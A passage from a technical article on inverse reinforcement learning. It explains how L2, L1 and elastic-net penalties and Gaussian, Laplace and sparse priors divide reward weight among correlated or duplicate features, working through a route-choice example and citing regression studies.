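where q is the fraction of cases in which the feature is 1 and s is the number by which the analyst divides it. With n = 100, λ = 10 and no rescaling, a feature present half the time keeps 71% of its coefficient, and one present 5% of the time keeps 32%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both keep 91%, though Larsson and Wallin found that the estimates then vary more from sample to sample. A designer who fits a reward with an unscaled indicator for a rare event, such as a near-collision, should expect the same kind of bias against it.

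In IRL, the standard deviation also depends on which trajectories the designer uses to compute it. Paving has a standard deviation of 0.4 over the demonstrations and 0.5 over the two available routes, counted equally. Either choice gives exactly proportional features equal contributions, because switching between them changes both features' standard deviations by the same factor. The two choices can lead to different splits when features coincide in the demonstrations but not elsewhere.

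Feature scale matters even in methods that promise only good imitation. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers every true weight vector of length at most 1, and length depends on units. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) calls this a hidden assumption that the scaling of the features is known. In its example with two features, the learned policy's reward divided by the expert's is

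1 − (c₁/c₂) ε/φ₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the true scales, φ₂ is the expert's average of feature 2, and ε is the error in matching the averages. With ε = 0.01 and φ₂ = 1, the ratio is 0.99 if the scales are equal. If c₁ is 1,000 times c₂, it is −9.

### Duplicate features make a concept cheaper to weight

If m identical features share a total weight s, each has weight s/m, and the penalty is

(λ/2) × m × (s/m)² = λs²/(2m)

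The m copies together behave like one feature with a penalty of λ/m, so the fit shrinks their total weight less. In the running example, the total weight is 0.90 for one feature, 1.08 for two and 1.16 for three. It approaches the unpenalized value of 1.386 as the number of copies grows.

Two well-known descriptions of the L2 penalty hold only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. Friedman and colleagues write that each of k identical predictors gets 1/k of the coefficient that one would get alone, and Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, writes that the coefficients of identical variables add up to the coefficient of a single one. At a fixed positive penalty, the copies' total is larger than that. In the example, a single feature gets 0.90, but two copies get 0.54 each rather than 0.45. The gap is small when the data dominate the penalty, which may be why the approximation is so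 common.

Duplicating a feature can mislead someone comparing weights. Suppose the same agent also makes 100 choices between a quiet and a noisy café, unrelated to the routes, and picks the quiet one 80 times. If one feature represents quiet and three identical features represent good roads, the total weight is 0.90 for quiet and 1.16 for good roads. Good roads then appear to matter 29% more, even though the agent chose equally consistently in both settings.

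Duplicates also shift credit between concepts that the demonstrations cannot separate. Suppose the designer describes paving with one feature and lighting with two, a lamp indicator and a visibility score. All three features equal 1 on route A and 0 on route B. Each gets a weight of 0.39, so lighting gets 0.77 in total and paving gets 0.39. With one feature per concept, lighting and paving had equal weight. Real feature lists often contain partial duplicates, such as the distance to the nearest car, the distance to the car ahead and the time needed to close that distance.

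### Nearly identical features

For features j and k that are similar but not identical, subtracting one stationarity condition from the other gives

wⱼ − wₖ = (n/λ)(f̄ⱼ − f̄ₖ − E_w[fⱼ − fₖ])

Let D be the range of fⱼ − fₖ over all possible trajectories, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. The average of fⱼ − fₖ in the demonstrations and its average under the model can then differ by at most D, so

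|wⱼ − wₖ| ≤ nD/λ

With n = 100, λ = 10 and D = 0.01, the two weights differ by at most 0.1.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved the best-known result of this kind, for linear regression. There a coefficient under an L2 penalty is the product of the feature and the residuals, summed over the data and divided by the penalty. Residuals, the differences between observed and predicted responses, thus take the place of the feature mismatch. For standardized features with sample correlation ρ, their grouping theorem states that

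|βᵢ − βⱼ| ≤ (1/λ₂) √(2(1 − ρ)) × Σ|y|

where λ₂ is the strength of the L2 penalty and Σ|y| is the sum of the absolute responses. The theorem requires the two coefficients to have the same sign, because Zou and Hastie's method, the elastic net, also includes an L1 penalty, whose slope cancels between two coefficients only if their signs agree. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, showed that the same bound holds for opposite signs, and tightened it for models that fit the data well.

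When applying the theorem to IRL, it is easy to use the correlation between features in the demonstrations, which can give the wrong answer. In the running example, the demonstrations never use route C, which is paved but dark, so paving and lighting are perfectly correlated and the theorem would seem to imply equal weights. The penalized fit with λ = 10 instead gives −0.16 for paving and 1.43 for lighting. The difference of 1.58 is exactly 10 times the probability that the model assigns to route C. The penalty is also useful here because without it the weights had no finite best values.

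When the log-likelihood is close to quadratic, a more precise calculation is possible. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation r under the model. The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so it multiplies the unpenalized estimates by

n(1 + r) / (n(1 + r) + λ) for the total weight

n(1 − r) / (n(1 − r) + λ) for the difference between the weights

The table shows results for n = 100 and λ = 10. The last column is for the case where the unpenalized weights are 1.386 and 0, as they would be for an agent that cares only about feature 1.

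| Correlation r | Share of total kept | Share of difference kept | Penalized weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 1.26, 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 50% | 1.00, 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 9% | 0.72, 0.60 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 1% | 0.67, 0.65 |

This shrinkage helps when the difference is due to chance. In the earlier example with two true weights of 0.693, it changes the unpenalized estimates of 1.69 and −0.31 to 0.75 and 0.57. But the penalized estimates for the agent that values only feature 1 are almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.60. Nearly equal weights are therefore very weak evidence that the demonstrator valued both features.

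Zou and Hastie describe the mechanism as decorrelation. With standardized features, an L2 fit behaves as if every correlation between features were divided by 1 + λ₂, and then shrinks all the coefficients. In their units the table's penalty is λ₂ = 0.1, so a correlation of 0.99 acts like one of 0.90.

Whether more demonstrations help depends on how the program scales the penalty. If the penalty is applied to the total log-likelihood with a fixed λ, the fit keeps half of the difference once n reaches λ/(1 − r). For λ = 10, that means 1,000 demonstrations at r = 0.99 and 10,000 at r = 0.999. The maximum-entropy algorithm in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) takes a regularization parameter as an input and sums the demonstrated features over trajectories, so a fixed penalty would lose influence as the dataset grew. Morales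 and Ferreri instead penalized the average log-likelihood. This keeps λ/n fixed, so the share of the difference that survives stays at (1 − r)/(1 − r + λ/n) however many demonstrations there are.

### Evidence from regression on real data

Sharma and colleagues used real datasets to examine the effects of correlated features and an L2 penalty in linear regression. Their results are still informative about IRL because the penalty acts on the eigenvectors of the feature correlation matrix in the same way as it acts on those of the covariance matrix in a maximum-entropy fit near its optimum.

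The two main datasets both contain groups of features that measure almost the same thing. One covers 21,263 superconducting materials, and the task is to predict the temperature below which each becomes superconducting. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten statistical summaries of each of eight properties, such as atomic mass and density. The other covers 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid, and the task is to predict how far each will move. Its 60 features are six local properties, such as density and energy, each averaged over ten distances.

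Sharma and colleagues first fitted the weights without a penalty, using ten data points per feature and repeating the fit on 500 resampled datasets. Many weights had a spread at least as large as their average. With 200 data points per feature, the spread shrank, but the averages hardly moved, and neighbouring features still had weights of opposite sign. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass are strongly correlated with each other and correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, yet their weights had opposite signs.

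Overfitting does not explain this pattern. With the larger samples, the superconductivity model explained 73.8% of the variance in the training data and 73.5% in the test data, and the glass model explained 74.1% and 73.9%. Opposite signs on similar features can be a stable property of the best linear predictor, since the small difference between two similar features may carry information. But they are a poor guide to which physical quantity matters. The weighted mean of atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the superconductivity model, but its variance inflation factor was about 10,000, so the other features could almost completely reproduce it.

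An L2 penalty of α = 0.1 substantially reduced how much the weights varied between resampled datasets and removed most of the alternation in sign. Sharma and colleagues use α for the penalty per data point, which corresponds to λ/n here and is unrelated to the confidence parameter in Bayesian IRL. Each weight tended to take the sign of its feature's own correlation with the target. As the penalty grows very strong, each weight approaches that correlation divided by α, regardless of the other features.

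They also derived a limit on the remaining instability. For an eigenvalue μ of the correlation matrix, the penalty changes the contribution to the variance inflation factor from 1/μ to μ/(μ + α)². This expression is largest at μ = α, where it equals 1/(4α). Since the factor for any feature is a weighted average of such terms, it can't exceed

1/(4α)

A penalty of α = 0.025 therefore ensures that the factor is at most 10, a common threshold for severe collinearity. Sharma and colleagues computed the largest factor in the two physics datasets and five others, on wine quality, infrared temperature measurement, household energy use, online news and El Niño. In all seven, it stayed close to the bound over a middle range of α.

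Under a penalty, weights with a low factor would change little with a new sample, but they may still be far from the true ones. For two features with r = 0.99, a penalty of α = 0.1 reduces the factor from 50 to 0.64. The same penalty gives weights of 0.72 and 0.60 to an agent that cares only about feature 1. The estimates are stable mainly because the penalty has removed most of the difference between the two weights that the data could have revealed.

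Predictive accuracy is little help in choosing α. In the two physics datasets, test performance improved slightly as α rose from very small values and began to fall only above about 0.1. Citing earlier work, Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can change drastically over a range of α in which prediction is essentially unchanged. Their own results partly support this, since their measure of how sharply weights jump between neighbouring features fell steadily as α increased. They conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of α when interpreting the weights.

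The quadratic approximation gives the same result for maximum-entropy IRL. For the agent with unpenalized weights of 1.386 and 0, and features with r = 0.99, the weights at λ/n = 0.001 are 1.32 and 0.06, which suggests that only feature 1 matters. At λ/n = 0.1 they are 0.72 and 0.60. This increase in the penalty lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.006 per demonstration, which makes a typical demonstration 0.6% less probable.

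## How an L1 penalty chooses

An L1 penalty adds the same cost for every unit of weight, however large the weight already is. The fit maximizes

L(w) − λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

and returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior with b = 1/λ. In linear regression, statisticians call this method the lasso. It sets many weights to exactly zero, so people use it to shorten long lists of features. A common description adds that it picks one feature arbitrarily from a correlated group. That is true of some collinear features and false of others.

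### A tolerance on each feature mismatch

The slope of the penalty is λ for a positive weight and −λ for a negative one. At zero the penalty has a kink, which can balance any slope of the log-likelihood between −λ and λ. At the maximum, therefore:

f̄ⱼ − E_w[fⱼ] = λ/n if wⱼ > 0

f̄ⱼ − E_w[fⱼ] = −λ/n if wⱼ < 0

|f̄ⱼ − E_w[fⱼ]| ≤ λ/n if wⱼ = 0

Under an L1 penalty, all features with nonzero weights have a remaining mismatch of the same size, λ/n. The mismatch therefore shows which features can have nonzero weight but doesn't determine how large their weights are, as it does under an L2 penalty, where each weight is proportional to its feature's remaining mismatch.

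With λ = 10 and the 100 route choices, λ/n is 0.1. If the designer lists only paving, the condition is 0.8 − sigmoid(w) = 0.1. The model then gives route A a probability of 0.7, and the weight is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. At a weight of zero, the mismatch is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so any λ of 30 or more leaves the weight at zero.

The same fit also solves a second problem, known as the dual. It finds the distribution q over trajectories that has the highest entropy while satisfying, for every feature,

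|f̄ⱼ − E_q[fⱼ]| ≤ λ/n

To see why, give each feature a multiplier uⱼ ≥ 0 for the lower limit on E_q[fⱼ] and a multiplier vⱼ ≥ 0 for the upper limit. The Lagrangian is

entropy(q) + Σⱼ (uⱼ − vⱼ)(E_q[fⱼ] − f̄ⱼ) + (λ/n) Σⱼ (uⱼ + vⱼ)

For fixed multipliers, the q that maximizes this is proportional to exp(w·f) with wⱼ = uⱼ − vⱼ, which is the maximum-entropy model. Substituting it back leaves

log Z(w) − w·f̄ + (λ/n) Σⱼ (uⱼ + vⱼ)

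to minimize over the multipliers. The minimum never needs both multipliers for one feature, so uⱼ + vⱼ = |wⱼ|, and the expression is the penalized log-likelihood divided by −n. A multiplier can be positive only if its limit binds. A feature therefore gets weight only when its mismatch reaches the tolerance.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (*Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, 2007) derive this as one case of a general theory and credit the L1 result to earlier work by Kazama and Tsujii. They wanted to map where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. Averages over so few sightings almost never equal the true averages, so they required the model's averages only to be close to the observed ones. Their theory allows a different tolerance for each feature. Its guarantees cover how well the fitted distribution predicts, not whether the weights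 are right.

In the dual of the running example, the tolerance requires P(A) to lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and the distribution with the highest entropy in that range has P(A) = 0.7. Adding lighting repeats the same requirement, so the total weight stays at 0.85 with one feature, two or ten, whereas under the L2 penalty it grew with each copy. An L1 fit would remove the distortion in the café example by giving quiet and good roads a total of 0.85 each, although a reader would have to add up the three road weights to notice.

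### Identical features on the same scale

The idea that the choice is arbitrary goes back at least to Zou and Hastie, who wrote that the lasso tends to select one variable from a highly correlated group and "does not care which one is selected". A lemma in the same paper shows that, for identical features, if one division of the total weight is optimal, so is every other division in which the weights do not have opposite signs.

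In the running example, the weights (0.85, 0), (0.42, 0.42) and (0.20, 0.65) all give the same likelihood and the same penalty of 8.5. The pair (1.85, −1) has the same total, but its penalty is 28.5. The L1 penalty rules out weights of opposite sign and leaves all other splits tied, including the even one.

The split then depends on the numerical routine. Coordinate descent, a common method, adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. Starting from zero, it raises the first weight to 0.85. The second feature's mismatch is then exactly 0.1, which is not enough to move its weight from zero. Whichever of paving and lighting the designer lists first therefore gets all the weight. Breheny's lecture notes, *Stability and the elastic net*, point out that coordinate descent can give different lasso estimates for different orderings of the features. A gradient method that starts from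 equal weights and treats all features alike would instead return 0.42 for each.

### Features on different scales

If the designer again counts lamps, route A has features (1, 2). The mismatch for lamps is always twice the mismatch for paving, so it reaches 0.1 when the mismatch for paving is only 0.05, and paving gets a weight of exactly zero. Setting the mismatch for lamps, 2(0.8 − P(A)), equal to 0.1 gives P(A) = 0.75. The total reward is then log 3 ≈ 1.10, which gives a weight of 0.55 per lamp.

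The L1 penalty predictably puts all the weight on lamps, because one unit of reward on route A requires one unit of weight on paving but only half a unit on lamps. A tiny difference in scale has the same effect. If the lighting feature equals 1.01 on route A, lighting still gets all the weight, whereas an L2 penalty would give it 50.5% of the total reward.

| Features of route A | L2 weights | L2 total reward | L1 weights | L1 total reward |
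|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1, 1 | 0.54, 0.54 | 1.08 | any nonnegative pair adding up to 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.39 | 1.16 | any nonnegative weights adding up to 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1, 2 | 0.25, 0.50 | 1.24 | 0, 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 1, 10 | 0.01, 0.14 | 1.38 | 0, 0.13 | 1.32 |

With two lamps on route A, paving would get no weight whatever the choices between A and B. Schneider and Ewald (2017) proved in *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* that the feature values and the penalty alone can make the lasso exclude some features, whatever the response data are.

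For two features, the argument can be drawn on a plot where a point represents the paving mismatch on the horizontal axis and the lighting mismatch on the vertical axis. The tolerance confines the point to a square that extends 0.1 in each direction from the origin. Because lighting is a fixed multiple of paving, the point must also lie on a line through the origin. With two lamps, the line has slope 2 and leaves the square through its top edge, where only the lighting mismatch has reached the tolerance. With identical features, the line has slope 1 and leaves through a corner, where both mismatches have reached it.

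Standardizing can therefore make the result less predictable. Dividing two exactly proportional features by their standard deviations makes them identical, which restores the tie between them under the L1 penalty. Standardizing removes the influence of units, but the split then depends on the order of the features or the starting weights.

### When the solution is unique

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) works out when such ties occur with more than two features. All solutions at a given penalty make the same predictions and have the same sum of absolute weights. A feature's weight can be zero in one solution and nonzero in another, but it can't be positive in one and negative in another.

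For collinear features to tie, all those involved must have reached the tolerance. After each feature is multiplied by the sign of its mismatch, one of them must also be a weighted sum of the others, with coefficients that add up to one. Identical features meet the requirement on coefficients because the coefficient is 1, but a feature that is twice another does not, because the coefficient is 2.

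Suppose a designer lists the distance to the car ahead, the distance to the car behind, and their average. The average has coefficients of ½ and ½ on the two distances, which add up to 1, so different ways of splitting the weight can have the same L1 penalty. If the designer lists the sum instead of the average, the coefficients add up to 2. When both distances should have positive weight, the fit then puts as much weight as it can on the sum, because one unit there replaces one unit on each distance.

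Tibshirani illustrates the averaging case with a small regression on ten features, in which feature 4 is the average of features 2 and 3. Two standard algorithms gave different answers at the same penalty. Linear programming then gave the full range of each weight over all solutions:

| Feature | First algorithm | Second algorithm | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.893 | −0.893 | −0.893 | −0.893 |
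| 2 | 0.620 | 0.869 | 0.246 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.624 | 0 | 0.623 |
| 4 | 0.497 | 0 | 0 | 1.247 |

Tibshirani calls features 3 and 4 dispensable because each has zero weight in some solution, although no solution gives both zero weight. Feature 2 is indispensable, even though features 3 and 4 determine it exactly, because replacing it completely would increase the sum of absolute weights.

If the feature values come from a continuous probability distribution, ties have probability zero, even with more features than data points. Tibshirani extends this result from squared error to any smooth, strictly convex loss, including that of logistic regression. The extended result applies to maximum-entropy IRL if the rows of the data matrix are the possible trajectories, with features measured relative to one reference trajectory. A unique solution also has no more nonzero weights than the matrix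 has rows. If the agent only chooses between two routes, the matrix has one row, so an L1 fit would give weight to at most one feature, even if the designer had measured twenty continuous ones.

Features that take only a few values can easily break the guarantee, because exact relations between them are common. The bird models include features that equal 1 when a quantity such as temperature exceeds a cutoff. If no place on the map has a temperature between two cutoffs, the features for those cutoffs are identical. In a driving model, indicators for speeds above 50 and above 52 would be identical if none of the compared trajectories had a speed in that range.

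Lane indicators behave differently because they add up to one. Among sets of lane weights that differ only by an added constant, the L1 penalty is smallest when the median weight is zero, and the L2 penalty is smallest when the mean weight is zero. Suppose a driver takes three lanes 60, 30 and 10 times in 100 demonstrations. With an L1 penalty and λ = 10, the fitted probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weights are 0.51, 0 and −0.41. The second lane's weight is zero only because the lane ranks in the middle, so it doesn't show that the driver is indifferent to that lane.

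With an even number of lanes, the median can be any value in a range. If the driver takes four lanes 45, 35, 12 and 8 times, the second lane's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.13, and the other three weights shift with it.

### Nearly identical features

A unique solution can still change greatly from one dataset to another. In the earlier example, two features had correlation r = 0.99 and true weights of 0.693 each, and chance pushed the unpenalized weights to 1.69 and −0.31. With n = 100 and λ = 10, an L1 penalty changes them to 1.29 and 0. The L2 penalty gave 0.75 and 0.57. If chance had favoured feature 2 by the same amount, the L1 weights would be 0 and 1.29.

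In the quadratic approximation, the fit drops one of these features whenever their demonstrated averages differ by chance by more than about 0.013. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.014, so this happens in more than a third of datasets. The table gives the approximate share of datasets in which the fit keeps each feature, for an agent that values both equally and for one with true weights of 1.386 and 0.

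| Correlation r | True weights | Keeps both | Keeps only feature 1 | Keeps only feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.693, 0.693 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.386, 0 | 41% | 59% | under 1% |
| 0.99 | 0.693, 0.693 | 64% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.99 | 1.386, 0 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 0.999 | 0.693, 0.693 | 23% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.999 | 1.386, 0 | 22% | 51% | 28% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the fit nearly always keeps both features if the agent values both, so the usual description is wrong in that case. At 0.999 the fit usually keeps only one, and which one it keeps is weak evidence of what the agent values. The fit keeps feature 1 alone in 51% of datasets when the agent values only feature 1, but also in 28% when the agent values only feature 2. A zero weight therefore doesn't establish that the agent places no value on that feature. More demonstrations help. With 10,000 demonstrations,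 r = 0.99 and λ still at 10, the fit would almost never drop either feature if the agent valued them equally.

An L1 penalty can make a unique and informative choice between features that coincide only in the demonstrations. If the agent could take route C, which is paved but dark, and never does, the L1 fit with λ = 10 gives paving a weight of exactly 0 and lighting a weight of 1.54. The unused route makes this possible because it is evidence against the explanation that the agent values only paving.

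### The elastic net as a tie-breaker

Zou and Hastie designed the elastic net to keep groups of correlated features together while still setting other weights to zero. It combines the two penalties:

λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + (λ₂/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²

Any positive λ₂ makes the solution unique, because splits with the same L1 penalty differ in their sum of squared weights. Identical features then get identical weights. With λ₁ = 10 and a very small λ₂, paving and lighting get 0.42 each, and the total stays at 0.85. Tibshirani proved that, in linear regression, the elastic net solution almost always approaches the lasso solution with the smallest sum of squared weights as λ₂ goes to zero.

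A larger λ₂ also makes the total weight depend on the number of copies, as it does under an L2 penalty. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 10, the total weight is 0.58 for one feature, 0.69 for two and 0.73 for three.

The elastic net can still give zero weight to one of two collinear features. With two lamps on route A and λ₁ = λ₂ = 10, the weights are 0 for paving and 0.49 per lamp. Paving's mismatch is 0.07, still below the tolerance of 0.1, so the L1 part keeps its weight at zero and the L2 part has no effect on it.

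For the nearly identical features with r = 0.99, the same penalties change the unpenalized weights of 1.69 and −0.31 to 0.70 and 0.52, which are closer to the true weights of 0.693 than the L1 estimates are. But unpenalized weights of 1.386 and 0, typical of an agent that values only feature 1, become 0.67 and 0.55. Like the L2 penalty, the elastic net makes the estimates more stable but makes the two agents look almost the same.

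Whether this is an improvement depends on whether similar features have similar weights. Breheny simulated regressions with 50 observations and 100 features, five of which had equal nonzero coefficients. When correlations were high, the elastic net estimated the coefficients more accurately than the lasso, especially if the five relevant features formed one correlated group. When correlations were near zero, the lasso was often more accurate. As a counterexample, Breheny describes two nearby genetic variants that people may tend to inherit together, although one is harmless and the other very damaging. Breheny still considers dividing the weight equally a reasonable compromise, because the data can seldom show which variant is damaging.

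### L1 penalties in inverse reinforcement learning

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* applies the L1 penalty to the reward of each state, which is the weight on an indicator for that state. The rewards must lie between −R_max and R_max and make the observed policy optimal. Within these constraints, the linear program maximizes the sum over states of the difference in value between the observed action and the best alternative, minus λ times the sum of absolute rewards.

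The grid with two rows of two cells shows how this program assigns credit. Suppose the agent always takes the upper row and the discount factor is 0.9. The only real choice is at the start, where the difference in value between the rows is

R(upper first) + 0.9 R(upper second) − R(lower first) − 0.9 R(lower second)

Each unit of reward adds 1 to the objective in the first upper cell and 0.9 in the second, and the penalty subtracts λ in either case. If λ is above 1, all rewards are zero. If it is between 0.9 and 1, the first upper cell gets R_max, the first lower cell gets −R_max, and the second cells get zero. If it is below 0.9, all four rewards are at their limits.

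The objective is linear in the rewards of this grid's cells, so rewarding one cell does not reduce the benefit of rewarding another, whereas the features in a maximum-entropy fit divide a fixed total. Each cell's credit depends on whether its coefficient exceeds λ.

Zhu and colleagues derived a formula for the penalty at which the whole reward becomes zero. In this grid, that penalty is 1. They recommend a value slightly below it to find the simplest reward. That would give all the credit for the upper row to its first cell, only because discounting makes the second cell count for less. They also tested the program on a grid of 256 states with a known reward, using λ = 2. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true policy in 94% of states. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true reward, where 1 would mean they were proportional.

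Robotics researchers later used the L1 penalty to choose among named features. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) introduced path integral IRL, which learns a cost function for continuous movements and assumes only that each demonstration is better than similar movements. The researchers wanted to be able to specify a broad set of candidate features and used regularization to select among them, according to *inverse optimal control*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' project page on this work.

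Kalakrishnan and colleagues used the method to learn a cost for choosing among the many joint positions that put a robot's hand in the same place, and a cost over whole trajectories that a motion planner then used for grasping and manipulation. They report that the method outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings. This result supports using L1 to obtain good movements from a long list of features, but it doesn't show whether the selection is stable. Testing that would require repeating the selection on new demonstrations and checking whether the same features are selected again.

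*Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control* (Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson, 2015) describes the algorithm in more detail. It compares each demonstration with sampled movements around it, much as Wu and colleagues did for driving. Because the L1 penalty has no defined slope at zero, the original version used a solver that searches one combination of weight signs at a time. Researchers can choose λ by cross-validation, which tests predictions on demonstrations left out of the fit. But two nearly identical features predict almost equally well, so cross-validation does little to distinguish between them.

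Mainprice and colleagues used the algorithm to predict how a person reaches across a table beside a coworker. Their features were eight measures of smoothness and 16 distances, one from each of four points on one person (pelvis, wrist, elbow and shoulder) to each of the same points on the other. Many of these distances are probably correlated, since the joints of an arm move together. The researchers dropped the L1 penalty because they found the weights sparse enough without it.

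Some distances from the reaching person's pelvis nevertheless got high weights. Mainprice and colleagues explain that these weights had little effect on the movement because the pelvis moves much less than the arm. An L1 penalty could have removed them. If a feature varies by less than the tolerance λ/n across the sampled movements, its mismatch cannot reach that tolerance, so its weight must be zero.

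They also refitted the weights seven times, leaving out one of seven reaching motions each time, and plotted the average and standard deviation of each weight. This only partly tests stability, because any two of the fits share five of their six motions, so the weights would probably vary more across new recordings. Predictive accuracy is also little help in judging the individual distances. On a measure of the gap between predicted and actual joint positions, the learned cost scored 30.98, and a simple cost that ignored all 16 distances scored 34.06.

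## What Gaussian, Laplace and sparser priors do to the split

A penalized fit returns one set of weights, whereas Bayesian IRL can return a posterior distribution over weights. For collinear features, the width of this posterior depends on the prior. A narrow prior gives a narrow posterior even if the demonstrations contain no information about the split.

### Gaussian priors

For two identical features with total weight s, let d = w₁ − w₂ be the difference, so that w₁ = (s + d)/2 and w₂ = (s − d)/2. Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance v, which corresponds to an L2 penalty with λ = 1/v. Since w₁² + w₂² = (s² + d²)/2, the posterior is

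p(s, d | D) ∝ L(s) exp(−s²/(4v)) × exp(−d²/(4v))

where L(s) is the likelihood, which depends only on the total. The last factor contains no data. The posterior of the difference is therefore a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2v, exactly like its prior, however many demonstrations arrive.

The variance of each weight combines the two parts:

Var(w₁ | D) = (Var(s | D) + 2v)/4

Unlimited demonstrations reduce Var(s | D) to zero but leave the v/2 term, so the standard deviation of a single weight can't fall below 71% of its prior value.

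The table gives the results for the running example, with 80 trips on the paved and lit route out of 100.

| Prior variance of each weight | Posterior mean ± standard deviation of each weight | Standard deviation with unlimited demonstrations | Probability that both weights are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 ± 0.25 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 1 | 0.68 ± 0.72 | 0.71 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.70 ± 2.24 | 2.24 | 25% |

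With a prior variance of 0.1, each weight is more than two standard deviations above zero, so both features look well established. With a variance of 10, the same choices give no reason to think both weights are positive. The posterior of the total hardly differs between the last two rows, so almost all of the change comes from the prior on the difference.

The narrow posterior can also assign very low density to the true weights. Suppose the agent cares only about paving, with true weights of 1.386 and 0. With the prior variance of 0.1, the true paving weight is more than three standard deviations above its posterior mean. More trips on the same two routes would not correct this, because the true difference of 1.386 between the weights was already three standard deviations from zero under the prior.

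Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the general rule for parameters that the likelihood does not determine. In the notation here, it is

p(d | s, D) = p(d | s)

Once the total s is known, the data add nothing about the difference d, so the posterior is a valid probability distribution only if the prior for d given s is also valid. With a flat prior on both weights, the total has a valid posterior but the split does not, because a constant density over an infinite line cannot integrate to one.

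For features that are only nearly identical, the demonstrations narrow the difference slightly. With two features of variance 1 and correlation r, and a log-likelihood close to quadratic, the posterior variance of the difference is its prior variance multiplied by

1 / (1 + vn(1 − r))

With 100 demonstrations, r = 0.99 and v = 0.1, 91% of the prior variance remains. The 9% reduction equals the share of the estimated difference that the L2 fit keeps, as shown earlier. At v = 1, half of the prior variance remains. The same data reduce the variance by a larger fraction when the prior is wider.

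### Laplace priors

For two weights, the Laplace density is proportional to exp(−(|w₁| + |w₂|)/b). For any two numbers, |w₁| + |w₂| equals the larger of |s| and |d|, so the prior is proportional to

exp(−max(|s|, |d|)/b)

For a positive total, this density is constant while d lies between −s and s, which is the range where neither weight is negative. Outside that range it falls exponentially. Paving's share of the total is therefore as likely to lie between 0 and 10% as between 45 and 55%. A Gaussian prior with v = 0.1 instead gives the even split about 18 times the density of a split that puts the whole total on one feature.

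With b = 0.1, which corresponds to the L1 penalty with λ = 10, the posterior for each weight is 0.45 ± 0.32, and the probability that both are positive is about 90%. This posterior does not favour putting all the credit on one feature. The feature selection that L1 penalties are known for comes from reporting the posterior mode instead of the mean.

If the lighting feature equals 1.01 on route A instead of 1, the MAP estimate puts all the weight on lighting. However, the posterior density at that split is only about 9% higher than at the all-paving split, and lighting's average share of the reward is about 51%. With two lamps on route A, the density is more than 200 times as high at the all-lighting split as at the all-paving split. Paving still contributes about 12% of the total reward on average, whereas the MAP estimate gives it no weight.

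*Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar gap in sparse regression, where the lasso estimate has good theoretical guarantees that the posterior mean under the same prior lacks. It cites a result by Castillo and colleagues that the full posterior concentrates around the true coefficients more slowly than its peak does. Sampling from the matching posterior therefore may not give sensible error bars for an L1-penalized estimate.

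Under the Laplace prior, unlike the Gaussian, the demonstrations widen the distribution of the difference d, raising its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.60. The rule p(d | s, D) = p(d | s) still holds, but under a Laplace prior the plausible range of d depends on s, and the demonstrations support a larger s than the prior suggested. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) studies this indirect learning, in which data inform an undetermined parameter through its prior connection with a determined one. In the running example, it widens the range of plausible splits without favouring either feature.

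### Equal priors give equal posterior means

The even average under Gaussian and Laplace priors follows from symmetry alone. Call a prior exchangeable if swapping the features' weights leaves its density unchanged, so that p(w₁, w₂) = p(w₂, w₁). The likelihood for identical features depends on w₁ + w₂, which the swap also leaves unchanged. Hence

p(w₁, w₂ | D) ∝ L(w₁ + w₂) p(w₁, w₂) = L(w₂ + w₁) p(w₂, w₁) ∝ p(w₂, w₁ | D)

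The posterior is symmetric too, so the two weights have equal posterior means, if those means exist, and each is half the posterior mean of the total. The weights also have the same posterior medians, intervals and probability of being positive. The same symmetry argument applies to any number of identical features.

The posterior mean weights on the collinear features would be equal whatever the demonstrator did and however strongly the prior favours sparse solutions. The mean describes the posterior worst under the priors that favour sparsity most.

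### Horseshoe and spike-and-slab priors

Statisticians who expect most coefficients to be zero often use priors that concentrate more sharply at zero than a Laplace prior while allowing large values. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, describe two widely used ones. A spike-and-slab prior sets each weight to zero, or very near it, with probability 1 − π and otherwise draws it from a wide distribution, the slab. The horseshoe prior is continuous:

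wⱼ ~ N(0, τ²λⱼ²), with λⱼ drawn from the positive half of a Cauchy distribution

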